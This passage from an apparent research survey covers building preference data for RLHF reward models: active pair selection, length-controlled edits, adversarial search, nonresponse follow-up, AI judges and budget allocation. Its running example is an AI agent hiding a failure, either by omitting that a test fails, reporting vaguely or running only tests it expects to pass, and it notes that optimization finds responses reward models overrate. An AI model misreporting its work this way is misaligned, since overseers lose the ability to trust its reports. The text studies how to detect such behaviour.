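The determinant may also be the wrong target. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that it rewards reducing uncertainty even when the winner is already clear. With an estimated reward difference of 3 ± 2, one response is almost certainly better, but with 0.2 ± 1, either could be. Their method picks the second pair because its interval includes zero. In one constructed case with 100 features, where one weight is 0.1 and the rest are 1, the number of labels needed falls from the order of 10,000 to 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But their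 goal is to predict the winner of each pair. A policy's behavior also depends on the size of the score differences, and Zhao and Jun leave open how their criterion relates to the final policy.

Recent experiments give mixed results on whether active selection is worth the extra effort. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active with random selection for five ways of estimating uncertainty. Active selection was clearly better for three, including ensembles. It was no better for the paper's own method, and it failed for dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from actively selecting pairs from the current policy's responses during DPO, although doing so made each round of labeling and training take about 20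 times as long. One exception was a small Gemma model that sometimes collapsed during training. With one judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average under random selection, with large variation between seeds, and hardly changed under active selection.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report much better results. They had 30 models from 12 families answer each prompt, then chose a pair that probably contained one good response and one bad one. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from fixed selection rules with as little as a sixth of the labels. Oh and colleagues also favored pairs with a large predicted gap, so the pool of candidates may explain much of the difference, since 30 models give the selection method more to choose from than one policy does. The studies also differ in other ways, including their baselines, and generating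 30 responses per prompt takes a lot of compute if people or judges see only two.

### Building pairs that differ in one feature

Zhang and colleagues widened the pool of responses by asking a model for diverse ones, but the kind of variety this adds depends on how the model interprets "diverse". A developer who knows which contrast is missing can create it more directly by editing responses.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, edited responses to separate length from content. They took 50,000 existing pairs in which annotators had preferred the longer response, and had GPT-4o-mini produce about 945,000 variations. Some kept the meaning and changed the length, while others kept the length and made the content better or worse. The researchers then tested a reward model on the edits that changed only length. In 47% of the pairs, more than half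 of these edits reversed its preference.

Retraining reward models on about 412,000 of the new pairs raised their accuracy from 25% to 49% on human comparisons in which the shorter response had won. That is only as good as guessing, but the models no longer systematically chose the longer response. The effect on policies was more impressive. Their win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 19% to 37% after statistically controlling for length, and their responses became 45% shorter.

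The researchers labeled the new pairs without having anyone judge them. If shortening response A to the length of B reversed the reward model's preference, they labeled B the winner. This assumes that the shortened version kept everything valuable in A, but a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains something useful. The edits can also introduce new shortcuts. If GPT-4o-mini lengthens answers by adding filler, the reward model may learn to penalize filler and still be biased by length.

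The same approach could supply the missing comparisons between honest and concealing reports. A developer could take an honest report on a coding task, delete the sentence admitting that a test still fails, and ask annotators which report is better. If a behavior appears in one response in a million, 200 such edits would provide as many contrasts as about 100 million random pairs. But the honest report would always be longer, so the labels couldn't separate honesty from length. In some pairs, the developer should replace the deleted sentence with a harmless one of equal length, and in others make the concealing report longer.

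Real concealment may look different from a deleted sentence. An agent that hides a failure might describe all its work vaguely, or run only the tests it expects to pass. A reward model trained on pairs made by deleting sentences might miss both. The few real examples a developer has are therefore especially valuable for testing whether training on artificial pairs generalizes to real cases.

### Adversarial search and new prompts

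In adversarial collection, people or programs look for bad responses that the reward model scores highly, and annotators then compare them with better ones. Optimizing against the reward model already finds many of these responses. In the earlier example with 10,000 candidates, a developer who sent annotators the top-scoring response to each prompt, paired with an ordinary one, would almost always get a comparison that falls in the gap.

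Searching among responses the policy might plausibly give is usually better than searching among all possible strings. An unrestricted search tends to find ungrammatical text, as it did for Christian and colleagues, and annotators would spend their time rejecting nonsense. Human attackers can think of stranger strategies than a sampler will produce, but they have blind spots too, as the crowdworkers' attack dataset showed.

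Some gaps require new prompts. For agents, a developer can run the policy on realistic tasks in a sandbox, save the state just before an important decision, and continue from there several times. The continuations share a history, so annotators can compare what the agent did next without rereading the whole task. For languages with little data, prompts from people who speak them will include subjects that translated English prompts leave out.

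Survey researchers often combine several incomplete sampling frames, such as lists of landline and cell phone numbers. A developer can do the same with user logs, attack prompts, agent tasks and prompts written by speakers of different languages. A behavior is then missing only if no source contains it, so combining sources with different gaps helps more than combining similar sources.

When sources overlap, some prompts have more than one chance of selection. To correct for this, each prompt can be weighted by one divided by the expected number of times it is selected. If the developer samples 1% of user logs and 5% of attack prompts, a prompt that appears only in the logs gets a weight of 100, and one that appears only among the attacks gets 20. A prompt in both gets 1/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 17. The weighting matters for estimates of average behavior, but less for a reward model that can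 recognize an attack from its text.

### Following up on skipped comparisons

For nonresponse, the pairs already exist and the developer needs their labels. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed in 1946 that mail surveys handle nonresponse by sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who didn't reply and letting each interview stand for several nonrespondents.

In the earlier thumbs example, users gave 24 positive and 4 negative ratings to 1,000 replies, of which 60% had pleased them. Suppose the developer picks 100 of the 972 unrated replies at random and persuades each of those users to answer. About 59 will say they were pleased. The estimate is then

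(24 + 972 × 0.59) / 1,000 = 60%

with a standard error of about 5 points. In training, each of the 100 new ratings would get a weight of 9.72.

The follow-up has to reach nearly everyone in the sample. If 20 of the 100 users never answer, they represent about 19% of all replies, and the estimate could fall anywhere in a 19-point range. A second automated request would probably reach mainly the users who nearly responded the first time, so the developer may have to pay people or call them. In a paid labeling task, the developer can follow up on skipped comparisons by giving a random sample of them to experts with more time. Experts may judge differently from the original annotators, though, so they should also label some pairs that weren't skipped.

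Another strategy is to ask questions that people are more likely to answer. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, choose each survey question by multiplying its expected information by the estimated chance of a reply. If 30% of people answer a question worth 1 unit of information, its value is 0.3. If 90% answer a question worth 0.5 units, its value is 0.45, so the method asks the second question. This uses respondents' time well, but it could leave the hardest comparisons unlabeled when applied to preference data. The method also leaves the estimate unchanged when someone doesn't answer, which is safe only if not answering is unrelated to the preference.

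### Labels from AI judges

AI judges make it affordable to label far more pairs, and Melikidze and colleagues used one throughout. A judge can label rare contrasts that a small human budget would have missed, but only if they are in the pool. The judge may also have been trained on data with the same gaps. If it prefers agents that make needless tool calls, as some judges did in the benchmark described earlier, it would reproduce that error in the new labels.

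Oh and colleagues found that when they used a small judge, some policies reached win rates above 90% while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger reward models led to lower win rates and smaller drops in accuracy.

One way to correct for the judge's errors is to have it label every pair and have experts label a random subset, as in doubly robust estimation. The developer chooses the subset, so each pair's probability of getting an expert label, its propensity, is known exactly. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the honest response in 80% of them. Experts label a random 200 of these pairs and prefer the honest response in 120, while the judge prefers it in 160. The corrected estimate is 80% − 40/200, or 60%. A judge can be reliable in one domain and poor in another, so separate corrections for chat, coding and agent tasks would need an expert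 sample from each.

Huang, Li and colleagues suggest a different use for imperfect reward models, which is to help choose the responses that people compare. Their method has each reward model guide a policy, tests how often each policy beats the current one under the true preferences, and samples more responses from the winners. People still decide which response is better, so a bad reward model can waste some labels without making them wrong. A good one can widen the range of responses people compare.

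### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $60,000 to spend on two kinds of comparison. Ordinary pairs cost $1 each. Pairs about an agent hiding a failure cost $20 each, because someone has to construct them and an expert has to read the logs. Hidden failures currently appear in 0.1% of responses. For simplicity, assume the reward model has one reward difference to learn for each kind, and that 70% of annotators prefer the better response, which corresponds to a true difference of 0.85.

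The error variance for each kind is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. The best division of the budget is then

spending on each kind ∝ √(importance × cost per label)

The importance of a kind of response depends on the purpose. For estimating an average, importance is the square of the kind's share of responses, because the average multiplies the kind's error by that share. For scoring individual responses accurately, importance is the share itself. The share could also be the one expected after training. The last row assumes that optimization would raise hidden failures to 10% of responses.

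| Purpose | Ordinary pairs | Hidden-failure pairs | Standard error, ordinary | Standard error, hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the average in current use | 59,700 | 13 | 0.009 | 0.60 |
| Score responses in current use | 52,600 | 370 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| Score responses after training | 24,100 | 1,800 | 0.014 | 0.05 |

With 13 pairs, the standard error is nearly as large as the difference the developer wants to learn. That error falls by more than 90% from the first row to the last, while the standard error for ordinary pairs rises only from 0.009 to 0.014.

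The trade-off is harsher if ordinary use involves many preferences. If the ordinary pairs have to teach 100 features instead of one, their importance rises a hundredfold. Under the same rule, hidden failures then get 13% of the budget after training, or about 390 pairs. A developer who moved most of the money to hidden failures anyway could get a reward model that is good at catching dishonest agents but mediocre at judging ordinary answers. It might also penalize innocent reports that resemble dishonest ones, so some of the expensive pairs should compare two honest reports.

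Because the 10% figure is a guess, the developer could spend $20,000 first, train briefly, measure how often hidden failures occur, and divide the remaining $40,000 accordingly. If a sample of 10,000 responses still contains no hidden failures, their rate at that stage is probably below 0.03%, and most of the money can go to ordinary pairs. Some should still go to new prompts and adversarial search, and pessimism can limit the damage from gaps they miss.
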